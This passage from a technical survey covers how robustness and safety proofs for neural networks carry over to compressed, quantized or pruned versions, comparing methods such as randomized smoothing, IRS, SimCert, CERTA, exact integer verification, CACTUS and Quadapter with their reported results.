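A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a rocket, and chooses an action, which changes the state it reads next. *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) studies how to transfer a safety proof when one neural controller replaces another. An ordinary difference bound isn't enough because it compares the two networks on the same input, and after the first step the two systems may be in different states.

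They therefore require a bound that allows for different inputs. Two controllers K1 and K2 are (L, ε)-conformant if, for all states x and y in the chosen set,

‖K1(x) − K2(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ + ε.

When x = y, the condition reduces to the usual difference bound. To check the condition, Habeeb and colleagues merge the controllers into one network that outputs the distance between the two inputs and the distance between the two actions. An existing verifier can then test whether any pair of distances breaks the inequality. The controllers need the same number of inputs and outputs, but their hidden layers can differ, so the method also allows a replacement with fewer neurons.

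Suppose the physical system follows x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), where u(k) is the controller's action. If the two systems' states are d apart, their actions differ by at most L·d + ε, so after one more step the states are at most r·d + ‖B‖·ε apart, with r = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L. Starting from the same state, the distance after k steps is at most

‖B‖·ε·(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r),

or ‖B‖·ε·k if r = 1. If the original system's reachable states stay farther than this from every unsafe state, the new system is also safe for those k steps. The distance to the unsafe states plays the part that the margin plays for a classifier.

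The bound can grow quickly with the number of steps. In a system with one state variable, the values A = 1, B = 0.1, L = 2 and ε = 0.05 give r = 1.2, and the bound is about 0.13 after 10 steps and about 227 after 50. The actual states may stay much closer together. The controllers K1(x) = −2x and K2(x) = −2x + 0.05 satisfy the condition with these values, but both pull the state towards a fixed point, and their states never differ by more than 0.025. The bound does not reflect this because it uses norms, which discard the sign of the controller's response, just as the general margin rule discards the sign of each score's change.

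Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on controllers trained to land a rocket. They found that the conformance check was feasible and that the systems stayed close to each other in practice.

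## Transferring statistical certificates

A difference bound has to hold for every input in a region, so a single rare input can prevent a developer from transferring the proof. Statistical certificates have a small, stated probability of error, but they work on much larger networks. Most come from running the network on random samples, which takes no more computation per sample than ordinary use and needs no access to the weights. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives similar reasons for preferring them on large systems, where deterministic verification takes too much computation and depends too heavily on how the system is built.

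### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a more stable one. For an input x, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and records the label f gives the noisy copy. It repeats this many times, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the label A. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns A for every input closer to x than

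R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A standard normal variable falls below 1.645 with probability 0.95, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the certified radius is 0.822.

The formula works because moving x by a small distance r moves the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies by r, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, f gives the label A to everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the shift is directly toward that boundary. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Since f might be this worst case, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

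Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Within a radius of 0.822, one pixel of an MNIST image can change by up to 0.822 if no other pixel changes, but if all 784 pixels change equally, each can change by only 0.029. The certificate therefore covers a different kind of region from the ε = 0.1 boxes in the template experiments.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certifier counts labels on perhaps 100,000 noisy copies. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation for proportions, to find a lower bound on p with, say, 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the certifier abstains. The guarantee is uncertain only because p is estimated. If the bound on p is correct, the guarantee holds for every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

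*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, makes clear that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. A device that runs the compressed network once per image gets no guarantee from the certificate. A network and its smoothed version can behave very differently. In Ugare and colleagues' smoothing experiments, one ResNet-50 labelled 9.6% of test images correctly on its own and 48.8% after smoothing.

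### Incremental Randomized Smoothing

Compression can change p, and estimating it again takes another 100,000 runs per image. Incremental Randomized Smoothing (IRS), the method of Ugare and colleagues, keeps the old estimate and measures how often the original and compressed networks' predictions differ.

Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that the original network f and the compressed network f′ give different labels to the same noisy copy. If f′ doesn't answer A, then either f didn't answer A or the two networks disagreed. So f′ answers A with probability at least p − ζ, and if this is above one half, the smoothed compressed network has a certified radius of

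σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.95 and ζ = 0.02, the radius shrinks from 0.822 to 0.738.

This resembles subtracting a difference bound from a margin, but rare disagreements now have little effect because ζ measures how often they occur. In the two-neuron example, with σ = 0.2 around (0.5, 0.5), the original network labels 98.57% of noisy copies correctly and the pruned network disagrees with it on 2.14%. The certified radius therefore falls from 0.438 to 0.361. The corners of I1 are 0.141 from the centre, so the smoothed pruned network is robust on all of I1. Box analysis of the pruned network itself returned "unknown" on this region.

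IRS saves time because a proportion near zero is easier to estimate than one near one half. The variance of an estimate from n samples is q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true proportion. For a target error of 0.5% at 99% confidence, Ugare and colleagues calculate that an estimate takes 216,900 samples if q is 0.5 and 41,500 if q is 0.05. If two networks agree on all 1,000 noisy copies, the bound on ζ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.007, from (1 − ζ)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001.

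Suppose the original network gave the label A to 95,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, and the developer can run the compressed network only 1,000 times. The old sample gives a lower bound on p of about 0.948. If the two networks never disagree in the 1,000 runs, IRS subtracts 0.007 from that bound and certifies a radius of 0.78 at σ = 0.5. Without the old sample, 1,000 runs that returned A 950 times would give a lower bound of only 0.927 and a radius of 0.73.

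This advantage disappears when p is close to 1, since p is then as easy to estimate as ζ. IRS therefore doesn't use the old estimate when p is above 0.99 or 0.995, depending on the dataset, and samples the compressed network in the usual way.

For each noisy copy, IRS stores the original network's label and the random seed that produced the noise, so it can recreate the same copies and run only the compressed network on them. With fresh noise it would have to run both networks, which takes twice as long. The stored data took up less than 2 MB in the largest experiment.

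If the bound on p is wrong with probability at most α and the bound on ζ with probability at most β, then the probability that at least one is wrong is at most α + β. This holds even if the two errors are dependent, so IRS can use the same noise for both estimates. Ugare and colleagues set α and β to 0.001 each, for a total of 0.002 per image, which allows for one wrong certificate on average over 500 images. A wrong bound on p also affects every compressed network that the developer certifies from it.

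### Speedups on image classifiers

Ugare and colleagues tested residual networks with 20 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and with 50 layers on ImageNet. They compared how long IRS and ordinary smoothing took to reach the same average certified radius on 500 images, counting the radius as zero for any image the classifier got wrong or abstained on. The times exclude certifying the original network.

With 100,000 samples for the original and σ = 1, IRS certified an 8-bit version of the 110-layer network in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a speedup of 4.1×. On ImageNet, it cut the time from 53.93 to 40.58 hours, a speedup of 1.33×. A broader comparison used 10,000 samples for the original and 100 to 1,000 for each compressed network, with these average speedups:

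| Network | σ | 16-bit float | 8-bit integer | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 0.5 | 1.79× | 1.77× | 1.63× | 1.39× | 1.13× |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 1.0 | 2.85× | 2.65× | 2.5× | 2.09× | 1.39× |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 0.5 | 1.97× | 1.77× | 1.83× | 1.6× | 1.23× |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 1.0 | 3.02× | 2.6× | 2.7× | 2.25× | 1.63× |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 0.5 | 1.2× | 1.19× | 1.19× | 1.04× | 0.87× |
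| ImageNet, 50 layers | 1.0 | 1.43× | 1.43× | 1.36× | 1.15× | 0.87× |

Pruning 20% of the weights raised the average ζ on ImageNet to between 0.07 and 0.09, and IRS became slower than certifying from scratch. For 8-bit quantization, the average ζ was between 0.006 and 0.01 for all the networks. The quantization values are close to the lowest bound that 1,000 samples can give, so the true disagreement rates may be much lower.

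More noise helps IRS because it moves p away from 1, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. The smoothed 110-layer network classified 76.6% of images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 55.6% at σ = 1, the setting that produced the 4.1× result. IRS also helps only when the developer wants to use fewer samples for the compressed network than for the original. On the 20-layer network, it lost its advantage once the compressed network used more than about 70% as many samples as the original.

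Two later papers suggest that IRS may save less time in some settings. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapts IRS to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text prompts. It changes the prompts instead of the weights, which often causes more disagreement than the roughly 1% that IRS handles well, and the speedups range from 0.94× to 1.68×. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification from scratch nearly tenfold by calculating the effect of the noise on a local linear approximation of the network. Reusing old samples saves less time if a developer can use that method.

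### SimCert

SimCert, a tool by Li and colleagues, compares the outputs of the two networks directly, without smoothing either. The user chooses a region, a tolerance ε and a fraction γ. The compressed network passes if its output differs from the original's by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the region's volume.

In SimCert, γ = 99.99% means that the networks may differ by more than ε on up to 0.01% of the region. Li and colleagues call γ a confidence level, but it doesn't measure sampling error, because SimCert calculates its bound without drawing samples. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, a correct certificate has no exceptions within its radius.

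The calculation has four steps:

1. Put back any pruned neurons with their outputs fixed at zero.
2. Track the difference between the networks layer by layer, as NeuroDiff does, until two linear functions of the input enclose it: δᴸ(x) ≤ f(x) − f′(x) ≤ δᵁ(x).
3. Treat the input coordinates as independent random numbers, spread evenly over the region, and calculate the mean and variance of both functions.
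4. Bound the probability that δᵁ exceeds ε and the probability that δᴸ falls below −ε, and subtract both from 1.

If the result is too low, SimCert can split the region and repeat the calculation on each part. It can also search for the largest region that reaches the required γ.

Step 4 uses Bernstein's inequality. If a random variable has variance v and never strays more than M from its mean, it exceeds the mean by t or more with probability at most

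exp(−t² / (2v + 2Mt/3)).

PROVEN, an earlier tool for single networks, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which accounts for a variable's range but not its variance. Compression usually changes outputs by small and similar amounts, so the variance is low and Bernstein's bound is often tighter.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with one input x between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.5, and the bounds δᴸ = 0.09x − 0.45 and δᵁ = 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees similarity on 13.9% of the region and Bernstein's on 23.6%. Both are far below the 77.8% that the linear bounds imply, since δᵁ never exceeds 0.43 and δᴸ is at least −0.5 whenever x is at least −0.556. That percentage is easy to calculate directly with one input but much harder with many, which is why SimCert uses an inequality.

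On two MNIST networks with layers of 1,024 neurons, where 15 pixels could vary, SimCert certified radii 53% and 44% larger than PROVEN's method at γ = 99.99%. The pruning test used a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons and let 30 random pixels vary. The table compares the largest change per pixel that each method could certify.

| Share pruned | Tolerance ε | NeuroDiff, every input | PROVEN's method, 99.99% | SimCert, 99.99% |
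|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Excluding 0.01% of the inputs from the guarantee increased the radius by 9–20% over NeuroDiff's worst-case bound. The tolerance was also looser at 15% pruning, so the larger radius there doesn't mean that heavier pruning is safer.

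An attacker could still search for the excluded inputs, so SimCert's guarantee suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks. Even for random disturbances, it assumes that the inputs vary independently and evenly. A camera fault that changes neighbouring pixels together could produce the excluded inputs much more than 0.01% of the time. Similar outputs also prove that the label stays the same only if the original network's margin is large enough.

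### Larger models

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about images. They added noise to the image, used a second language model to judge each answer harmful or harmless, and took the majority verdict. Running 1,000 noisy copies on four A100 GPUs took 38 seconds. Running 100 took 2.8 seconds and gave a certified radius about 60% as large. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the prompt, and it assumes that the judge is wrong less than half the time. They did not transfer certificates to a compressed model, but sample counts this low would make it faster to certify one from scratch.

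Text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise, so researchers who study quantized language models often measure disagreement on ordinary inputs instead. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the fact that a compressed model's error rate is at most the original's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree, an argument much like the one behind IRS. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. For 4-bit versions of the small language models DistilBERT and GPT2, the paper bounds the increase in error at about 2%, with 99% confidence.

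*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement on individual cases. Two models that are each 90% accurate could differ on 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different ones.

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, let the compressed model answer only when it is confident enough. Their method, CERTA, is for deciding whether to accept or reject a statement extracted from a patient's record. It measures the gap between the compressed model's scores for "accept" and "reject", and passes the case to the original model if the gap is below a threshold. Using a sample of cases on which both models have run, CERTA picks the lowest threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on disagreement is within the target, usually 5%. The bound has 90% confidence after a correction for trying 50 thresholds.

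The tests covered eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the 4-bit format NF4, the compressed models could answer between 82.2% and 100% of cases. These shares come from choosing and checking the threshold on the same data, but a stricter version that used separate data gave similar running costs. For one 72-billion-parameter model, NF4 cut peak memory from 146.3 to 43.0 GB.

Disagreement can stay within an overall limit of 5% but be much higher for one kind of decision. Of the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B's "reject" decisions, 17.4% differed from the original model's. Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject". With these thresholds, three of the eleven models had to pass every "reject" decision to the original. In their tests, the separate thresholds also kept disagreement within the target when the mix of decisions changed, while disagreement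 could exceed the target with a single threshold.

CERTA's guarantee is an average over future patients who resemble the sample, so it does not apply to any one patient or to small changes to the text. It also covers only agreement with the original model, so if the compressed model repeats the original's mistake, CERTA counts that as a success.

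## Certifying the compressed network directly

With a guarantee of agreement like CERTA's, a developer must still infer the compressed network's behaviour from the original's. Some researchers would instead prove the property directly on the deployed network. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* that a quantized network needs its own certificate, because quantization can create or remove counterexamples. A developer who checks only the original may therefore deploy a vulnerable network or reject a safe one.

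### How often the original's verdict is wrong

In *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner measured both kinds of error. They trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. For 244 images, they compared the verdict for the original, in real arithmetic, with an exact verdict for each quantized version. Each pixel could change by one or two grey levels.

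| Bits | Original robust, quantized not | Quantized robust, original not | Ordinary accuracy, quantized | Robust accuracy, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |

The original network had an ordinary accuracy of 94.7% and a robust accuracy of 91.4%. At 6 bits, the original's verdict was wrong for more than a quarter of the images, but ordinary accuracy had also dropped by 21 points. The 6-bit network therefore probably mislabels most of those images even without an attack, and a plain accuracy test would have exposed this. At 9 and 10 bits, the original's verdict was wrong for two images out of 244, one in each direction. The risk is small, but a proof is supposed to exclude it.

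Using more bits does not always bring the robustness verdict closer to the original network's. Giacobbe and colleagues built a tiny network in which the second class's score equals the input and the first class's score is always 3 in exact arithmetic. Rounding the intermediate values changes the first class's score to 4 with one fractional bit and to 2 with two, but leaves it at 3 with three. If the first class should win for inputs between 0.5 and 2.5, every version is robust except the one with two fractional bits. If the second class should win for inputs between 2.5 and 6.5, only the version with two fractional bits is robust.

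*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similarly erratic verdicts on small classifiers and suggests that the properties involved were already close to failing. This fits the subtraction rule for difference bounds, under which a large margin stays positive when the scores change slightly.

Quantization can affect properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' maths scores, and calculated the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who are identical except for gender. That difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, but the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 and so did not reveal the change.

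### Exact verification of integer networks

To get exact verdicts, the same researchers used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. Their formula represents each number as a bit vector, a string of bits of fixed length, and reproduces the device's four steps for every neuron:

1. Multiply the integer inputs by the integer weights and add the products.
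2. Shift the sum right by F places, which divides it by 2ᶠ and discards the fraction.
3. Add the bias.
4. Clamp the result between zero and an upper limit.

The formula also requires the input to lie in the region and the output to violate the property. Any solution is a counterexample that works on the device. If the solver shows there is none, the property holds.

The way the formula groups a long sum greatly affects solving time. Hardware adds the products one after another, but Giacobbe and colleagues repeatedly split each sum in half, which gives the same result because they reserve enough bits to prevent overflow. On the 6-bit network, this cut the solver's median time per query from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. Above 6 bits, the solver finished queries within the 16-hour limit only with this grouping, taking a median of 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10.

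Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, simplify the formula before solving it. They run a box analysis on the integer network and use the intervals to delete clamping cases that cannot occur. They also shorten each bit vector to the length its interval requires, and replace some multiplications with shifts. For example, if the formula already contains 3·x, they can obtain 6·x by shifting its bits one place.

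The experiment used a 6-bit MNIST network with the same layer sizes. The table compares the share of queries solved with the earlier formula and with the simplified one, both run on the same underlying solver.

| Largest change per pixel, in integer steps | Earlier formula | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time for solved queries fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Most of the gain came from the box analysis, an imprecise method that takes little compute and runs inside the exact solver. The solver settled 318 of 391 queries with it and only 107 without it.

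Integer programming offers another exact encoding. If the device divides x by 4 and rounds down to get y, then y is the only integer for which

4y ≤ x ≤ 4y + 3.

These constraints are linear, so an integer linear programming solver can handle the rounding exactly. Extra variables with values 0 or 1 select the clamping case. *QVIP* (2022) takes this approach. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that their method scales better than earlier verifiers for quantized networks.

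*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that addresses a different threat, an attacker who flips bits in the memory that holds the weights. A proof of robustness for the original weights alone would not cover this threat. BFAVerifier first encloses the effects of all possible flips in an abstract shape. If that doesn't prove the property, it passes an equivalent mixed-integer program to an exact solver.

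Network size remains the main limit. The largest network Giacobbe and colleagues tested was a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. Queries on its 6-bit version took a median of 3 hours 39 minutes, and every query on the 7-bit version timed out. *ARQ* (2024) likewise observes that researchers have used many deterministic methods only on small networks.

### Whether integers make the problem harder

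Henzinger and colleagues used complexity theory to try to explain the gap between verifiers for integer and real-valued networks. They proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the specification can combine the bits of the outputs freely. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

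Their proof turns a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers into a network whose neurons hold 2ᵏ bits each, so that a single value can store a variable's entire truth table. The description of the problem stays short because writing the width 2ᵏ in binary takes only about k digits.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, say that many readers have misunderstood this result. They prove that verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks, even with bit-level specifications. The problem is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network on it, and check the output. A few digits cannot specify a huge bit width here, because the network's own weights are written at that width. The PSPACE result requires both a bit-level specification and a width given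 separately from the weights. Local robustness only compares scores, which linear constraints can express, and verification with linear constraints is NP-complete whether or not the width is given separately.

So worst-case complexity does not explain why integer verifiers lag behind. Rounding may be a better explanation. Henzinger and colleagues also observe that it turns the smooth slope of a ReLU into a staircase with very many steps. Verifiers for real-valued networks get much of their speed from linear programming, which works badly on staircases.

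### Pruned networks can be easier to prove

Pruning has a more favourable effect on verification. In a box analysis, the half-width of a neuron's interval is the sum of |w|·r over its inputs, where w is the weight and r is the half-width of the input's interval. Deleting a weight removes a term from the sum. In the two-neuron example, pruning made the analysis more precise by making h2 stable on I1, but it also made the network less robust, cutting the true minimum margin from 0.638 to 0.222.

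Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found a similar trade-off in part of their results. They repeatedly trained a seven-layer convolutional network, pruned it, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. They also designed a training penalty, NRSLoss, that discourages unstable neurons. For a neuron with input bounds l and u, the penalty is

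−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²).

The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, and γ is a scaling weight that indicates how important the neuron's channel is. The penalty is therefore highest for unstable neurons in unimportant channels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Certified training optimises provable bounds, while adversarial training trains on examples from an attack.

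| Training | Weights kept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | all | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| Certified, magnitude pruning | 13% | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |
| Certified, magnitude pruning with NRSLoss | 21% | 62.2% | – | 51.2% |
| Adversarial | all | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial, magnitude pruning | 3% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |

With certified training, pruning improved both accuracies. With adversarial training, the pruned network withstood fewer attacks than the unpruned one, but the verifier proved far more of its queries. On the unpruned network, the verifier spent an average of 279 seconds per image, close to its 300-second limit.

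These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues verified the network on only 200 images after each round of pruning and reported the best round. At ε = 8/255, magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%.

### Training an integer network to be provable

Box analysis also works on integer networks if the verifier applies the device's rounding and clamping to both ends of each interval. Neither operation can reverse the order of two numbers, so the new ends still enclose every rounded and clamped value.

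Take the two-neuron network rounded to quarters, and suppose that the device stores weights in quarters and inputs in tenths. On I1, each input is 4, 5 or 6. The calculation is:

- The sum for h1 is 5·x1 + 4·x2, between 36 and 54. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives 9 to 13.
- The sum for h2 is 4·x1 − 3·x2, between −2 and 12. Dividing and rounding down gives −1 to 3, and clamping gives 0 to 3.
- The first score is 4·h1, at least 36, and the second is 5·h2, at most 15.

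The margin is at least 21 units of 1/40, or 0.525. This bound proves the property for the integer calculation itself, including the rounding between layers.

Lechner and colleagues use these intervals for training as well as verification. Their method, quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP), pushes the lower bound of the correct class's score above the upper bounds of the other classes' scores. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which would leave gradient descent without a useful gradient. QA-IBP therefore rounds when it computes the bounds but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.

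They also built a complete verifier for integer networks that runs entirely on a graphics processor, unlike the earlier ones based on constraint solvers. Completeness is possible in principle because an integer region contains finitely many inputs. The region I1 in the example contains nine. But a 784-pixel image has about 10³⁷⁴ variants if each pixel can go up or down by one grey level, which is too many for any verifier to check one by one.

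### CACTUS: one network for several levels of compression

QA-IBP trains for one integer format. CACTUS, which Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, introduced, trains a network so that several compressed copies of it will be provable. For each batch of images, it compresses the current network, evaluates the full network and the copies together, and updates the weights they share. The loss is

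L = (1/|C|) · Σ [λ·L_std(g) + (1 − λ)·L_cert(g)],

summed over every network g in the set C, which contains the full network and its compressed copies. L_std penalises wrong labels on clean images, and L_cert penalises weak bounds on perturbed ones. The weight λ settles at 0.75.

For L_cert, Xu and Singh use SABR, an existing method that computes bounds on a small box around an adversarial example instead of on the whole region. This improves accuracy but leaves out part of the region, so training alone doesn't certify the network. They run α,β-CROWN on each compressed network afterwards to certify it.

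In the pruning experiments, C contains the full network and one copy with a randomly chosen share of its weights, between 25% and 75%, removed. Because rounding has zero slope, CACTUS replaces quantization during training with a search for the most harmful change to the weights in which no weight moves by more than η. If the rounding step is at most 2η, rounding moves no weight by more than η, so the worst such change is at least as harmful as rounding. This argument requires the exact worst case, which the training only approximates, and it applies to the rounding of weights but not of the values passed between layers.

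The next table gives certified accuracy after pruning. For SABR and CACTUS, it shows the better of two pruning methods, neither of which CACTUS had used in training.

| Test | Share pruned | NRSLoss | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 50% | 97.82% | 95.09% | 97.16% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 70% | 96.21% | 95.73% | 96.02% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 50% | 90.25% | 87.14% | 93.15% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 70% | 90.67% | 86.61% | 91.87% |
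| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 50% | 61.24% | 58.08% | 63.16% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 70% | 61.88% | 57.27% | 64.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 50% | 30.48% | 34.52% | 34.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 70% | 30.56% | 31.73% | 32.46% |

Xu and Singh acknowledge one case in which another method slightly outperformed CACTUS. On MNIST at 70% pruning, NRSLoss reached 96.21% and CACTUS reached 96.02%. Their figures include a second case, at 50% pruning, where NRSLoss leads by 97.82% to 97.16%. In the last row, CACTUS leads SABR by 0.73 points, less than the standard deviation of either method over three runs.

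Some figures also look like mistakes. SABR's reported certified accuracy (95.73%) is higher than the same network's ordinary accuracy (94.85%), which is impossible. CACTUS's ordinary accuracies on the pruned MNIST networks are identical to two decimal places at both values of ε.

For 8-bit integers, the certified accuracies were:

| Test | QA-IBP | SABR | CACTUS | CACTUS before quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
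| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 95.21% | 56.14% | 95.62% | 98.16% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 91.24% | 15.23% | 92.01% | 92.89% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 56.90% | 17.86% | 58.33% | 60.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20.75% | 1.12% | 28.81% | 32.65% |

CACTUS beats QA-IBP on all four tests, but only the last gap is large. SABR's collapse is harder to interpret, because converting its CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 to 16-bit floating point cut ordinary accuracy from 79.21% to 67.18%, a surprisingly large loss for such a mild change. On a larger network, ResNet-18, the 8-bit version of SABR kept a certified accuracy of 41.23%, compared with 44.78% for CACTUS. The benefit of training for compression may therefore be a few percentage points rather than the forty that the small network suggests.

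Training for pruning took 416 minutes and training for quantization took 365, compared with 296 for SABR. A network trained for both kinds of compression had a certified accuracy of 31.20% when 70% pruned and 27.51% when quantized to 8-bit integers, about one percentage point below the networks trained for only one kind.

### Choosing the bit widths with a proof

A developer can also keep the trained network and look for a quantization that preserves the property. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, do this with a tool called Quadapter, which can give each layer a different number of bits. It makes two passes:

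1. Working back from the output, it finds a region at each layer from which the rest of the original network always produces a safe output.
2. Working forward from the input, it quantizes one layer at a time, with the fewest fractional bits that keep the layer's abstract shape inside its region.

Each region starts as the shape DeepPoly computes for the original network. Quadapter then moves both bounds of every neuron outwards by χ times half the width of the neuron's interval, and uses a mixed-integer solver to find how large χ can be.

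In the two-neuron example, the hidden box for I1 is [0.84, 1.26] × [0, 0.34], with half-widths 0.21 and 0.17. Using plain boxes, the widened region stays safe for χ up to about 0.92, which gives [0.647, 1.453] × [0, 0.496]. With one fractional bit, the first layer is the same as in the network rounded to halves, and its hidden box, [0.80, 1.20] × [0, 0.20], fits inside the widened region. One fractional bit also rounds the last weight to 1.5 and leaves a margin of at least 0.5, so it is enough for both layers.

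These regions resemble templates in that they are sets at an intermediate layer from which the property follows, and they also involve a containment check. But only a template has to be valid on the compressed suffix. In the example, the lowest margin from the region through the rounded suffix is 0.647 − 1.5·0.496 ≈ −0.10, so FANC would discard the region. Quadapter can still use it because the regions only guide the search towards a network that will pass the final check, which is a fresh DeepPoly proof on the output of the fully quantized network.

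Zhang and colleagues use this in a relaxed version that allows a quarter of the neurons in each hidden layer to leave their regions. They tested both versions on 250 tasks per network, each with one image and one radius for which DeepPoly had already verified the original network. The table gives the MNIST results. Sizes count only hidden layers with ReLU, and bits are averages for each layer, listed in order.

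| Network | Original accuracy | Solved, strict | Bits, strict | Accuracy, strict | Solved, relaxed | Bits, relaxed | Accuracy, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×100 | 97.79% | 250 | 6, 3 | 95.57% | 250 | 4, 4 | 96.59% |
| 2×100 | 97.63% | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.11% | 249 | 5, 4, 4 | 96.35% |
| 3×100 | 97.39% | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 95.47% | 208 | 8, 5, 4, 4 | 96.08% |
| 2×512 | 98.17% | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.48% | 227 | 4, 4, 4 | 96.97% |

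Depth caused more failures than width, because the regions shrink as Quadapter works back through the layers. On the widest network, computing the regions took an average of 18 minutes per task.

The low bit counts are less impressive because each task protects only one image. A developer ships one network for all images, and a quantization that is safe for one may fail on another. The experiments on backdoors, which are patterns that make a network assign almost any image to a chosen class, were closer to this situation because one choice of bits had to work for several images. For 3×3 patterns on the smallest MNIST network, Quadapter found a solution in 49 of 50 cases, but the first layer needed 12 bits on average. Quadapter quantizes only the weights and biases, so the values between layers remain real numbers.

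### The price of a fresh proof

The case for direct certification is strong when the alternative is trusting the original network's verdict without further checks. It is weaker when the alternative is FANC or MUC-G4, which take candidate regions or cores from the original and prove them again with the compressed weights. The choice between these methods and direct certification depends mainly on how much computation each needs.

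Ugare and colleagues reply that one original network often has many compressed versions, and that proving each one from scratch takes the full verification time. At Giacobbe and colleagues' median times, checking one image at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits takes 20 hours in total. Henzinger and colleagues' simplifications weaken this reply, because reusing a proof can save little time on a query that takes 5 seconds.

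CACTUS further strengthens the case for proof sharing. A single training run yields a network that a developer can prune to several levels without retraining, and each level needs its own verification. Pruning also leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so stored proofs should transfer better than they would to the retrained networks in Li and colleagues' study.

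## How much compression a stored template survives

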